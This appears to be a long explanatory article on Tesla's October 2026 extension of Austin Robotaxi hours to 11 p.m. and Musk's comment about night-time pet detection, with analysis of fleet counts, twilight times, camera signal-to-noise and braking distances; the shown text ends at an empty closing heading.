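# Tesla's October 2026 extension of Austin Robotaxi hours to 11 p.m. and the limits of night operation

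## The Austin service and its hours, June 2025 to September 2026

Robotaxi is the ride-hailing service that Tesla, the American electric car maker, runs with driverless vehicles in Austin, Texas, and several other cities. Late on Friday 2 October 2026, the company announced that the Austin service would stay open until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. The change became news because Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the cars did not run later because the company was working on how to avoid pets that are hard to see in the dark. Tesla's cars use cameras to detect what is on the road, and Musk has for years dismissed the laser and radar sensors that competitors add. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, was already investigating whether Tesla's cameras detect hazards in poor visibility, according to the Chinese report *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题*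 (凤凰网, 2026). The new closing time was still an hour earlier than the original one. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, pointed out that the service had stayed open until midnight when it began fifteen months earlier.

### What Robotaxi is and who sets its hours

A customer orders a ride by signing in to the Robotaxi app and entering a destination inside the service area on its map. The app shows the fare and the expected wait before the car sets out. Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi* explains these steps to new riders. The app accepts requests only during certain hours, called the service window. Most of the cars are Model Ys, an SUV that Tesla also sells to the public. The Cybercab, a two-seat vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, joined them in September 2026.

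The software is related to Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driving system that Tesla sells to car owners, who must watch the road and be ready to take over while it is on. Musk called the Robotaxi version an improved FSD at the time of the launch, Fortune (2025) reported, and he has long treated the two as one project. In January 2025 he told investors that all Teslas would eventually drive without a human once they received an unsupervised version, according to Built In's *Tesla Robotaxis*. The difference between the two is large for night driving, because a person at the wheel can still brake if FSD misses a dog on a dark street, and an unsupervised Robotaxi has nobody to do so.

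"Unsupervised" here means that no Tesla employee sits in the car to watch or intervene. The Next Web explained in August 2026, in *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*, that remote operators can still advise a car or authorise a manoeuvre over a data link, and that Tesla does not disclose how often they do so.

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light reaching it from each direction. It needs light from the sun, street lamps or headlights, and software has to work out distances from the image. Lidar fires its own laser pulses and measures distance by how long each takes to return, about 200 nanoseconds for an object 30 metres away. Radar measures distance the same way with radio waves, and also uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi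 business, uses lidar. Tesla dropped radar from its cars in 2021 and uses only cameras, as Lambert noted.

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, including places, road types, hours, weather and light. Riders mostly notice these limits when they disrupt a trip. In *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, Lambert (2026) described a passenger whose short trip in September 2026 to the Domain, a shopping and office district in north Austin, took more than an hour because the Cybercab could not yet use highways.

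Limited service hours are weaker evidence of a technical limit than a ban on highways is. An outsider cannot tell from the closing time alone whether a company stops at 10 p.m. because its cars do not see well enough after that, because few people want rides, or because it needs the hours for charging and cleaning.

Tesla sets its own operating hours in Texas. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles keeps a register of the vehicles that an operator may run without a driver, but Texas has no permit system comparable to Nevada's, as The Next Web observed. Nevada's regulators had at that point allowed Tesla 10 vehicles after a request for 5,000. By early September they had approved 5,000 for the county around Las Vegas, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. No published account of the changes to Austin's hours attributes them to a state or city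 order. The public learns Tesla's reasons for the hours only when someone at the company gives them.

### From midnight to 2 a.m., with an employee on board

Tesla opened the service on 22 June 2025 with about ten Model Ys in South Austin. Invited riders, many of them prominent online supporters of the company, paid a flat $4.20 a trip. The app took requests from 6 a.m. to midnight, with limits in bad weather, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. Each car had a safety monitor, a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car.

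About September 2025 Tesla moved the Austin closing time to 2 a.m., as Teslarati's *Tesla adjusts one key detail of Robotaxi operations in Austin* reported. By then the service area had grown to about 170 square miles and the cars had begun to use freeways, for which Tesla moved the monitor into the driver's seat. On 13 September Tesla announced the same extension to 2 a.m. for its San Francisco Bay Area service, according to Notebookcheck. That service is separate and has a human driver at the wheel of every car, so its hours don't show what Tesla trusted the Austin cars to do alone.

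The 20-hour service day that followed was the longest Austin had before October 2026, and every car carried an employee at the time. With a monitor on board, a car may be driving well at 1 a.m., or the monitor may be catching what the cameras miss. Tesla has published nothing that would let an outsider tell which.

On 22 January 2026 Tesla began carrying members of the public without a safety monitor in the car, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Musk had said that the whole fleet would operate without monitors by the end of 2025. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president for AI, wrote in a post quoted by InsideEVs that the company was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles mixed in with the broader robotaxi fleet" and that their share would rise. Three months later Tesla had more than 40 Robotaxis in Austin, only about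 a dozen of them driverless, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026).

Those few cars also kept shorter hours than the rest. They worked only in daylight and usually stopped in mid-afternoon until 4 May 2026, when they began to run in the evening, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi service in Austin achieves monumental new accomplishment*. That spring, before the change, a rider could request a car until 2 a.m., but any car that arrived from late afternoon onward had a Tesla employee in it. The advertised hours were therefore longer, by most of a working day, than the hours in which the software drove without an employee in the car.

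On 3 June 2026, Tesla's Robotaxi account posted "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area," according to a Reuters report carried in ARY News' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). The post described where unsupervised cars could drive, but not how many of the fleet were unsupervised. Some readers took it to mean that the monitors had gone, including Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories that also publishes news about the company. Its *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026) cited a community count of about 20 unsupervised cars. The Miami Herald reported that Tesla had roughly 50 vehicles in Austin that month, and Waymo as many as 250. If the counts of 20 and 50 were about right, more than half of Tesla's cars there still had a monitor or were not in use.

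### The 10 p.m. closing time of August 2026

Tesla cut the Austin service from 20 hours a day to 16 in the first week of August 2026. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026) gave the new hours as 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., based on a 7 August post by Whole Mars Catalog, an X account that follows Tesla closely. 华尔街见闻 also placed the cut in August and gave the same hours before and after. However, Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi in 2026* (2026), published on 26 August, described 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., seven days a week, as an extension. That cannot be right for Austin if Basenor's earlier report was correct, but it may have been true of the cities that Tesla had added more recently.

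Monitored rides in Austin stopped at about the same time. Ethan McKanna, who created Robotaxi Tracker, a website where riders log their trips, counted 170 Austin rides in 54 different cars over two weeks in August, and none had a monitor on board. "Austin has seemingly stopped supervised rides for a couple weeks now," he said in remarks that The Next Web reprinted around 20 August, which puts the change within days of the new closing time. Cars that the site had listed as supervised were now running without an employee. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) noted that riders on social media described the same thing.

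If even 2 per cent of all Austin rides still had a monitor, the chance that a random sample of 170 rides would include none of them would be 0.98 to the power of 170, or about 3 per cent. So monitored rides had at least become rare, although this sample was not random. It consists of trips by people keen enough to log them, and McKanna had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's Robotaxi team, as The Next Web disclosed at the top of its article. The count is still better evidence than the June headline, because it rests on individual rides and McKanna saw particular cars change status.

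Tesla gave no reason for the shorter hours, as Basenor and 华尔街见闻 both noted. Basenor guessed that Tesla had still been sending out monitored cars late at night and cut the hours so that nobody who had booked a driverless ride would find an employee in the car. It added that Tesla may have wanted the same experience in Texas as in California, where state rules still required a safety driver. The first explanation fits the dates well, but the second is hard to follow, since closing at 10 p.m. in Austin does not remove a driver in San Francisco.

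The withdrawal of the monitors would explain the August cut, because the monitors had made the late hours possible. Before May, the unsupervised cars stopped in mid-afternoon. Once Tesla withdrew the monitors, the whole service could run only during the hours in which Tesla would let a car drive alone. If so, the advertised window shrank by four hours in August even though the unsupervised window, as far as the reports show, had grown by six or more since the spring. This explanation is inferred from the timing, and nobody at Tesla has confirmed it. A wish to save on night staff or low demand after 10 p.m. would also fit the dates. Musk's remark about pets does not settle the matter, because he gave it in October as the reason for not running later and did not connect it with the August decision.

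The cars still drove after dark under the new closing time. The sun sets in Austin at about 8:20 p.m. in early August, when the rule took effect, and at about 7:15 p.m. in early October. A 10 p.m. close therefore allowed more than an hour and a half of driving after sunset at first, and nearly three hours by the beginning of October. The 6 a.m. opening was also before sunrise in both months. Tesla limited the amount of night driving but still allowed it, so darkness alone cannot explain why it chose 10 p.m.

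### September 2026: Cybercabs, conflicting counts and a forecast

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began to offer Cybercab rides in Austin. "Anyone can take rides," Elluswamy said at the launch, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin* (2026). The Associated Press stressed that passengers cannot control the vehicle in an emergency, in a story The Texas Tribune published as *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). A monitor would not have the usual controls either, so Tesla could not put an employee behind the wheel in a Cybercab for difficult hours or roads. The new vehicle did not bring longer hours. In the first week of September the service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in all six of its driverless cities (Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa), according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi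 24小时全天候运营* (2026).

Tesla publishes no fleet figures, so it is hard to say how many cars were on the road in those hours. In late August the company described the fleet as much bigger but gave no number. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week*, put it at about two dozen cars, and within two weeks other reports put it at about 420. The main counts from August and early September differ mostly because they cover different things.

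| Count | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 420 | Tesla vehicles on the Texas register in early September: 375 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs | 华尔街见闻 |
| About 200 | Vehicles that trackers class as able to run unsupervised, a figure from CNBC | 华尔街见闻 |
| 94 | Number plates of unsupervised Austin cars, in one observer's tally of 18 August | Engadget |
| About 85 | Cars in active commercial use across the country, a community estimate | 华尔街见闻 |
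| 54 | Different cars in the Austin rides that users logged over two weeks in August | The Next Web |
| 28 | Active unsupervised cars in six cities, before McKanna revised his sources | The Next Web |
| About 17 | Austin fleet in August, down from about 25 in the spring | The Next Web |

The Texas register lists cars that have permission to operate, some of which may be parked, in testing or waiting for software, so it can overstate the number carrying passengers. Its figure also covers the whole state, while the 17 refers to Austin alone. Trackers tend to undercount because they record only the cars that somebody has ridden in or photographed, and their totals rise with the length of the period they cover. McKanna's count rose from 28 cars in six cities to 54 in Austin alone, which he told reporters was partly due to better data. Those 54 and the 30 or so he counted in Dallas and Houston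 come close to the community estimate of 85.

Tesla's mileage figures provide a rough check on the fleet counts. At the Cybercab event, the company said its cars had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The cars therefore drove 620,000 miles in about six weeks, or nearly 15,000 a day. With a fleet of 28, each car would have had to drive more than 500 miles a day, averaging 33 miles an hour without a stop for all 16 hours of the service window, which no city taxi does. With 85 cars the average is about 175 miles a day, and with 200 it is about 75, both believable. If Tesla's two mileage figures are right, the lowest August counts missed most of the fleet, although the register still overstates how many cars were at work.

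The day after the Cybercab launch, a user on X asked for rides late at night. Elluswamy replied that round-the-clock service would become possible in about a month, once Tesla had integrated the next piece of v15, the new generation of its driving software. According to 华尔街见闻, v15 has about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with about 1 billion in v14. Tesla was developing v15 along seven parallel tracks, merging each into the fleet's software when it was ready, and had merged about 40 per cent so far. Elluswamy did not say which piece he meant, whether the longer hours would come first to the Cybercab or the Model Y, or which cities would get them first.

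Running 24 hours a day instead of 16 would give each car 50% more time to earn money without Tesla having to buy more vehicles, and Waymo had been running through the night in San Francisco for years. Elluswamy's reply tied the date to a piece of software, which implied, a month before Musk mentioned pets, that software was the obstacle. But the reply was an informal answer to a stranger on social media, and Tesla had been about seven months late in Austin on its promise to remove safety monitors by the end of 2025. On 2 October, four weeks after the reply, the Austin service was still closing at 10 p.m.

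## The 11 p.m. extension and what Musk said, 2–3 October 2026

Late on Friday night, Tesla's Robotaxi account posted on X that the Austin service was "now available until 11pm" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk admits Tesla Robotaxi struggles to see pets at night. Lidar doesn't*). Musk reposted the announcement, restated the change of hours and added an explanation. "The main thing we're trying to solve," he wrote, was to make sure "we don't run over pets when they're hard to see at night." He gave an example: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark."

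Some reports date Musk's post to Friday 2 October and others to Saturday 3 October. Both are correct, depending on the time zone. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and this one gives 4:27 a.m. UTC on Saturday, which was 11:27 p.m. on Friday in Austin, 27 minutes after the new closing time.

Musk also replied to a user's comment below the post, suggesting that AI processing of the camera data could improve recognition at night, 凤凰网 reported. Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* gave the reply in English: visible-light cameras "can see very well in the dark" if AI counts the photons. Photon counting is Musk's term for giving the neural network near-raw sensor readings instead of processed images.

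### What the words support

Musk's post is good evidence of what he regarded as Tesla's main unsolved problem at night, but it contains no figure for how often the cars fail to notice an animal and no mention of a collision. It also doesn't rule out other problems. Ten days later, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'* (Price, 2026) reported that Tesla's expansion plans included screening for dangerous railway crossings, a hazard unrelated to animals.

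Readers reasonably inferred that the service closed at 11 p.m. because of pets, though Musk did not write that. He put the sentence about pets directly after the one about hours, and "the main thing we're trying to solve" most naturally means the main obstacle to running later. He could have meant night driving in general, with the hours set for some other reason, but then the remark would be an odd addition to an announcement about hours. Most of the coverage made the same inference. Lambert wrote that Musk had explained what kept the cars off the road after 11 p.m. *האתגר המפתיע של המונית האוטונומית של מאסק* (ריזמן, 2026), in the Israeli business daily Globes, called recognizing pets in the dark an unexpected difficulty in moving to later hours.

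Potter went further than Musk: "The holdup isn't weather or traffic. It's pets." Musk had not mentioned weather or traffic, so he had not ruled them out.

There is also some evidence that pets are not the whole explanation. Tesla gave the extra hour only to Austin, although its other driverless cities had also been closing at 10 p.m. Potter called the change a "local bump." In early October the sun sets between about 7:05 and 7:15 p.m. in all six cities, and pets are no easier to see in Dallas or Tampa, so something else must have determined which city went first. The reason may simply be that Tesla has run the service longest in Austin and knows the streets there best.

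The headlines made a stronger claim about what the cars can see. *Musk says Tesla’s robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026) attributed that inability to Musk, although the article's opening summary says more mildly that the cars were "still working on spotting animals that blend into the road." Musk said "hard to see" without specifying for whom, and a grey kitten on dark tarmac is also hard for a human driver to see.

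A problem can also be the main one left even if the cars usually handle it well. If, for illustration, the fleet came across ten such animals a night and detected 99% of them, it would still miss about one every ten days. Some people would call that reliable, but a company whose every accident makes the news might not. 凤凰网 recalled that many residents posted tributes after a Waymo killed a nine-year-old tabby named KitKat late one night in 2025.

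Tesla's manual supports the headlines better than Musk's post does. According to 凤凰网, Tesla warns in the manual that poor light, including at night on roads with weak or no street lighting, can limit the cameras' ability to provide accurate visual information. The warning is general and gives no failure rate, and manufacturers print such warnings partly for legal reasons. But it is Tesla's statement about its own cameras, and it covers far more than pets.

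Musk's reply about photon counting contradicts the headlines, since he maintained that cameras can see very well in the dark, but he attached a condition, and it is unclear whether the Austin cars met it. Potter took the line as describing what the software might achieve under ideal conditions, not how the fleet was running that week. Yet on an earlier earnings call, quoted by Teslarati, Musk had used the present tense, saying, "We use an approach which is direct photon count." If Tesla's cars already counted photons directly and could therefore see very well in the dark, it is puzzling that a kitten in the dark was still the main problem.

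A few things could explain the apparent conflict between Musk's two remarks. Tesla may have used the method in some software versions but not yet, or not fully, in the one that drove the Austin cars. The cameras may record enough light from the kitten, but the network may fail to recognise it, or recognise it too late for the car to brake. Or Musk may have overstated how well the method works. He has not said which explanation is right, and outsiders cannot tell from the two remarks how well a Robotaxi could see at 10:30 p.m. in October 2026.

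### How dark it already was at 10 p.m.

Tesla's Robotaxis in Austin operated after sunset, but some of the coverage gave the impression that they did not drive at night at all. The page heading of Lambert's article was "Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night," and *Elon Musk szerint a robotaxija már mindent tud*, on the Hungarian site PCWPlus, said that camera limitations made night operation impossible for now.

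Official almanacs work out sunset from the latitude φ, the sun's declination δ (its angle north or south of the equator) and the altitude h at which they count the sun as having set, which is −0.83° because of the sun's width and the bending of its light in the atmosphere:

cos H = (sin h − sin φ sin δ) / (cos φ cos δ)

H is the angle the Earth turns between solar noon and sunset, at 15° an hour. Austin lies at 30.3° north, and the declination on the evening of 2 October was about −3.9°, so H was 88.7°, or 5 hours 55 minutes. Solar noon in Austin that day was at about 1:20 p.m., so the sun set at about 7:15 p.m. Replacing −0.83° with −6° gives the end of civil twilight, when drivers can no longer make out much without artificial light. Using −18° gives the end of astronomical twilight, when the last sunlight has left the sky.

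| Austin | 7 August 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | 8:20 p.m. | 7:15 p.m. |
| End of civil twilight | 8:45 p.m. | 7:40 p.m. |
| End of astronomical twilight | 9:50 p.m. | 8:35 p.m. |
| Time from end of civil twilight to 10 p.m. | 1 hour 15 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |

By the beginning of October, the Robotaxis were driving for more than two hours after civil twilight every evening, with nobody on board to brake. They also started at 6 a.m., an hour before the morning's civil twilight. Tesla had kept the 10 p.m. close since early August, but the shorter days had already added about 65 minutes of night driving to each evening. The extension of 2 October added another 60 minutes.

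In *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*, Tangermann (2026) saw reason to doubt that Musk was being honest about his intentions, because the sky over Austin gets no darker between 10 and 11 p.m., apart from the effect of the moon. He argued that if the cars can cope with the dark at 9:30, it should make no difference whether they stop at 10 or 11.

This is a good objection to the idea that Tesla closed at 10 p.m. because it was too dark to drive after that, but a weaker one to the idea that Tesla wanted to limit how much its cars drove in the dark. Even if the risk of hitting a pet on each dark mile stays the same all night, closing earlier reduces the number of those miles and so the expected number of pets hit. Counting the early morning, the old hours allowed about 3 hours 20 minutes of dark driving a day in early October and the new ones 4 hours 20 minutes,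 an increase of 30 per cent. A company unsure how often its cars detect pets in the dark could sensibly increase dark driving in steps like this and watch what happened.

On that view, 11 p.m. was just the next step up from 10 p.m. and did not reflect any change in the light at that hour.

### What else differs late at night

Conditions other than light also change as the evening goes on, and several could give a company reason to stop service. Musk mentioned none of them, and there is little direct evidence that any influenced Tesla's decision.

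Street lighting is unlikely to explain the 11 p.m. limit, because street lamps usually stay on from dusk to dawn. Later at night there are fewer lit shop windows, porch lights and headlights, so a dark residential street may get somewhat darker. Nobody has reported measurements of this for Austin or linked it to the service hours.

A Robotaxi has fewer vehicles to deal with late at night, but those vehicles tend to go faster. The Robotaxi itself may also travel closer to the speed limit, so it has to detect an animal from farther away. This is a reasonable guess about roads in general, not a finding about Tesla.

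Musk's explanation would depend most on animals. If cats and dogs were on the road much more often after 11 p.m., the risk per mile would rise even though the light stayed the same. However, cats are often most active around dusk and dawn, and by October both fell within service hours. KitKat was killed late at night, but that is one case, involving another company's car in another city. The coverage mentioned one collision with a pet in Tesla's Austin record. In September 2025, a dog ran into the road in front of a Robotaxi, according to Tesla's report to NHTSA as described by 凤凰网. The dog ran off, apparently unhurt. That accident had as much to do with sudden movement as with visibility, and it does not help in choosing between 10 p.m. and midnight.

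Drunk drivers and pedestrians are a better reason to treat the late hours as different. Alcohol plays a part in a larger share of fatal crashes at night than by day, and Texas lets bars with a late-hours licence serve until 2 a.m., so people leaving them are on the streets after 11. Tesla had already run its service until 2 a.m. for most of a year with employees in the cars. What it saw then may have made it reluctant to send cars out without them, but this is conjecture.

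Remote support staffing could also have limited the hours, because someone has to be available when a car gets stuck or a passenger needs help, and night shifts cost money. Tesla publishes too little about its remote operators for an outsider to judge whether it did.

Low demand seems a less likely reason. Waymo's roughly 4,000 driverless vehicles run around the clock, as Popa noted, which suggests that people want rides at night in the cities it serves. Tesla had also thought it worth paying a monitor in every car to run until 2 a.m. Demand at 3 a.m. on a weekday could still be too small to justify running the cars.

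### Pets in October, software in September

A month before Musk's post, Elluswamy had tied 24-hour service to the next piece of v15. He did not mention animals, and Musk did not mention v15 when he reposted the announcement. The two explanations are compatible, because the software has to recognise a kitten and the missing piece of v15 may have been an improvement to recognition at night. By 12 October, according to Price's report, Musk was promoting a Robotaxi update meant to detect animals in difficult conditions at night, which makes this more plausible but does not establish that the update was Elluswamy's piece of v15.

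The timing fits less well. Elluswamy's forecast of about a month ran out around 4 October, and by then Austin had gained one of the eight hours it lacked for round-the-clock service. If Tesla had finished software that dealt with pets in the dark, one would expect it to open the whole night, since 3 a.m. is no darker than 11 p.m. The software may not have been ready, or Tesla may have put it into the cars and been extending the hours gradually while it checked the results. The pet problem and the v15 schedule may also have been separate, and Musk may have picked the one that was easier to explain in a post. Nothing either man wrote by 3 October rules out any of these explanations.

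### Admission or caution

Critics read the post as an admission about Tesla's choice of sensors. Lambert called detecting a grey animal on grey pavement at night the "textbook weakness of cameras" and presented it as a problem that lidar and radar handle. Tangermann took the same view. In France, Loupia (2026) used the title *Elon Musk reconnaît que les Robotaxis Tesla voient mal certains animaux* ("Elon Musk acknowledges that Tesla Robotaxis see certain animals poorly"). "Certain animals" is closer to what Musk wrote than "pets", because his example was a small animal of the same colour as the road.

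Others attributed the limited hours to caution. *Proč Robotaxi nejezdí celou noc?*, on the Czech site Novinky, said Tesla was holding back night service to protect animals that are hard to see. Musk encouraged this reading later in the month, in a livestreamed interview with the group Tesla Owners of Silicon Valley. After accusing Waymo of killing many pets, he said that "we don't want to run over the pets," according to Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail story. Potter combined the two readings, writing that cameras struggle with low-contrast animals and that the extra hour seemed to be as much as Tesla was "willing to risk."

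The two readings are compatible, since a careful company with a weak sensor would also keep its cars off the road at night. They differ over how large the weakness is and whether better software can remove it. Musk admitted that his cars did not yet handle one kind of object well enough in the dark. He did not concede that cameras were the wrong sensor, and his reply located the fix in how their images are processed. His post therefore does not establish Lambert's conclusion about sensors, which needs a separate argument from physics or test results.

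Tesla's actions partly support the view that it was being cautious. It gave up seven hours of possible fares a day in Austin, a real cost for a company that had promised investors rapid growth. But a grey kitten is as hard to see at 9 p.m. in October as at midnight, and Tesla was sending cars out at 9 p.m. with no one inside to stop them. It had evidently decided that the risk was acceptable for a few hours each night.

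How rare the case is also depends on what else is as hard for a camera to see as a grey kitten. If the cars struggle only with very small animals, pausing for a few hours a night looks especially conscientious. A person in dark clothes lying in an unlit street, or a tyre dropped from a truck, may offer just as little contrast, although both are much larger and so easier to pick out. Musk did not say whether the cars had trouble with these too. Neither he nor the reports on his post gave the most helpful figure, which is how often the cars miss an object of a given size per thousand miles driven in the dark, compared with human drivers.

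## Why a small grey animal on a dark road is hard for a camera to detect

A Robotaxi can stop for a kitten only if light reflects off the animal into the camera. That light must also differ enough from the light reflected by the road for the software to detect the kitten while the car still has room to brake.

### From the lamps to the sensor

On an unlit street, nearly all the light comes from the car's headlights. This light spreads out, so an animal twice as far away receives a quarter as much on each square centimetre of fur. Dark asphalt reflects perhaps a tenth of the light that hits it, and grey fur may reflect only a little more. The camera's lens focuses a tiny share of the reflected light on the sensor, where photons knock electrons loose in each pixel. The sensor's reading is in effect a count of these photoelectrons.

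Lambert wrote that a camera needs both light and contrast, and a scene can have one without the other. Headlights strike the road at a shallow angle, so with a lamp 65 cm above the ground, a patch of flat road 25 metres ahead receives only about a fortieth of the light that an upright patch of the same size would. Asphalt's rough grains reflect more light back to the car than this suggests, but in headlights alone an upright animal should still look brighter than the road. Street lamps light the road and the animal's back from above but leave the side facing the car in shade, so the animal looks dark against the paler road.

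Where a car's headlights mix with street lighting, a kitten's side and the road behind it can be equally bright at some point along the street. The kitten then almost disappears, even though neither light is especially weak. In Musk's example of grey kittens on grey tarmac, the matching greys may therefore matter as much as the dark.

A cat's or dog's eyes are easier to detect than the rest of its body, because a reflective layer behind the retina sends headlight beams back towards the car as two bright points. This happens only while the animal is looking towards the car.

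### The signal in a few hundred pixels

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects 20 photoelectrons on average, the count in a single frame will usually fall somewhere between 15 and 25, even when nothing in the scene changes. This variation is shot noise, and its typical size is the square root of the average, about 4.5 in this case. The sensor's electronics add a further error, called read noise, each time they measure a pixel. A kitten that looks 10% brighter than the road raises the average from 20 to 22, which is well within the random variation of one pixel. Software can find it only by pooling many pixels:

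signal-to-noise ratio = C·N·√k / √(N + σ²)

- C is the contrast, the difference in brightness between animal and road divided by the brightness of the road.
- N is the mean number of photoelectrons per pixel.
- k is the number of pixels that the animal covers.
- σ is the read noise, in electrons.

Each pixel on the animal differs from the road by C·N electrons on average, so k pixels together differ by k·C·N. The variance of one pixel is N + σ². Random errors partly cancel when software adds the pixels, so the typical error of the sum is √k·√(N + σ²). Dividing the total difference by this error gives the formula.

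With a contrast of C = 0.1, an image of the animal covering k = 256 pixels and read noise of σ = 2 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6.5 at N = 20 photoelectrons per pixel and 2.7 at N = 5. These inputs are illustrative and were not measured on a Tesla camera, but they are plausible. A pixel 3 micrometres wide behind an f/2 lens would collect roughly 10 photoelectrons in a sixtieth of a second from a very dim road surface, with a luminance of 0.1 candela per square metre.

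Whether a ratio of 2.7 is good enough depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. Front-camera video from a Tesla with the company's fourth-generation hardware is 2896 by 1876 pixels at 30 frames a second, according to Tesla North's *First Look*. Each frame contains about 21,000 patches of 256 pixels. If software flagged every patch that stood out by 2.7 times the noise, chance would produce about 75 false detections per frame. At 6.5 times the noise, it would produce one in roughly 11 hours of video. A common rule of thumb, named after the television engineer Albert Rose, puts the minimum for reliable detection at about 5. A neural network does not work patch by patch, and it can use shape and movement as well as brightness, but making it more sensitive to faint animals still produces more false alarms.

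Making up for lost contrast takes much more light. If C falls from 0.1 to 0.05, N has to rise from 20 to about 70 to restore the ratio to 6.5. Doubling the distance lowers the ratio even more when headlights supply the light, from 6.5 to 1.3, because a kitten twice as far away is dimmer and covers a quarter as many pixels.

The formula describes a best case because it assumes a perfectly uniform road surface. Real asphalt has cracks, oil stains, patches of newer tar and fallen leaves, many of which stand out by more than 10%, and more light makes them clearer too. The formula also leaves out motion blur and fixed-pattern noise, the small permanent differences between pixels that pooling does not average away. It covers only detecting that something is there, and recognising it as an animal takes more detail.

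Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, measured how quickly a real detector fails as N drops. They took images of 500 well-lit people from AODRaw, a collection of unprocessed photographs, many of traffic scenes, and darkened them digitally, reproducing the camera's noise. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which combines how many objects it finds, how often it is right and how tightly it draws a box around each one. The score fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10, and below 3.5 the detector found nobody.

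Physics alone does not explain that last result, because the formula still gives a ratio of about 11 at N = 3.5 for a person covering 7,500 pixels at a contrast of 0.1. The dataset contained almost nothing that dark, and Pais and colleagues did not brighten the darkened images, so the network was tested on images unlike any it had been trained on. A company with plenty of night footage could fix much of that problem by training, but it could do much less about detecting a kitten whose ratio is 2.7.

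### Twenty-five metres at 35 mph

A camera will detect almost any kitten eventually, because the signal grows quickly as the car approaches, but it may not do so early enough for the car to avoid the animal.

At 35 mph a car covers 15.6 metres a second. If the brakes take hold half a second after the animal becomes detectable, the car travels 7.8 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, then takes v²/(2 × 7), or 17.5 metres, for a total of about 25 metres. If the animal only becomes detectable at 20 metres, the car hits it at about 19 mph, and at 15 metres, about 27 mph.

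How large the kitten appears at those distances depends on the lens. Cars with the fourth-generation hardware have two forward-facing cameras, according to Not a Tesla App, a website that follows Tesla's software. The table uses assumed horizontal fields of view of 50° for one and 120° for the other. These are round figures for a normal and a wide-angle lens, not Tesla's specifications. The results are for a kitten 15 cm tall, with the 2,896 pixels spread evenly across each field of view.

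| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Kitten's height, 50° lens | Kitten's height, 120° lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 14 m | 34 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 35 mph | 25 m | 20 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 45 mph | 39 m | 13 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 65 mph | 75 m | 7 pixels | 3 pixels |

A sitting kitten 20 pixels tall and 13 wide covers about 260 pixels, close to the 256 in the worked example. Through the wider lens it would cover about 44, and the ratio at N = 20 would fall from 6.5 to 2.7. Newer sensors have helped. Teslarati's *Tesla is making a change to its exterior cameras* identified the current sensor as Sony's IMX963, which has 5 megapixels and better low-light performance than the previous generation's 1.2-megapixel cameras. With a sensor 1,280 pixels wide, typical of that older resolution, the kitten at 25 metres would be 9 pixels tall through the 50° lens.

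At 35 mph, a kitten is within reach of the car's low-beam headlights when the car has to react. The upper edge of the beam from a lamp 65 cm high, angled 1% downwards, meets the road 65 metres ahead. At 25 metres that edge is 40 cm above the ground, so the beam covers the whole kitten but only the lower legs of a human adult. The kitten is still hard to detect because it is small and may match the road. At 65 mph, the car would have to react before its low beams reached the animal.

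A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. Through the 50° lens, a cat 25 metres away running across the road at 5 metres a second moves about 11 pixels during an exposure of a sixtieth of a second, which is more than half the kitten's height in the table. Cutting the exposure to a two-hundredth of a second shortens the blur to about 3 pixels but reduces N by 70%. At 30 frames a second, the exposure also cannot exceed a thirtieth of a second.

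The half-second delay also leaves little time to confirm a detection. In those 15 frames of video, the network has to detect the shape, the software has to decide that it is worth stopping for, and pressure has to build in the brakes. Braking hard for a paper bag can hurt passengers or cause a rear-end collision, so the software should not do it on weak evidence. At 35 mph, the car travels another half a metre for each extra frame the software waits for confirmation.

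### What photon counting can and cannot recover

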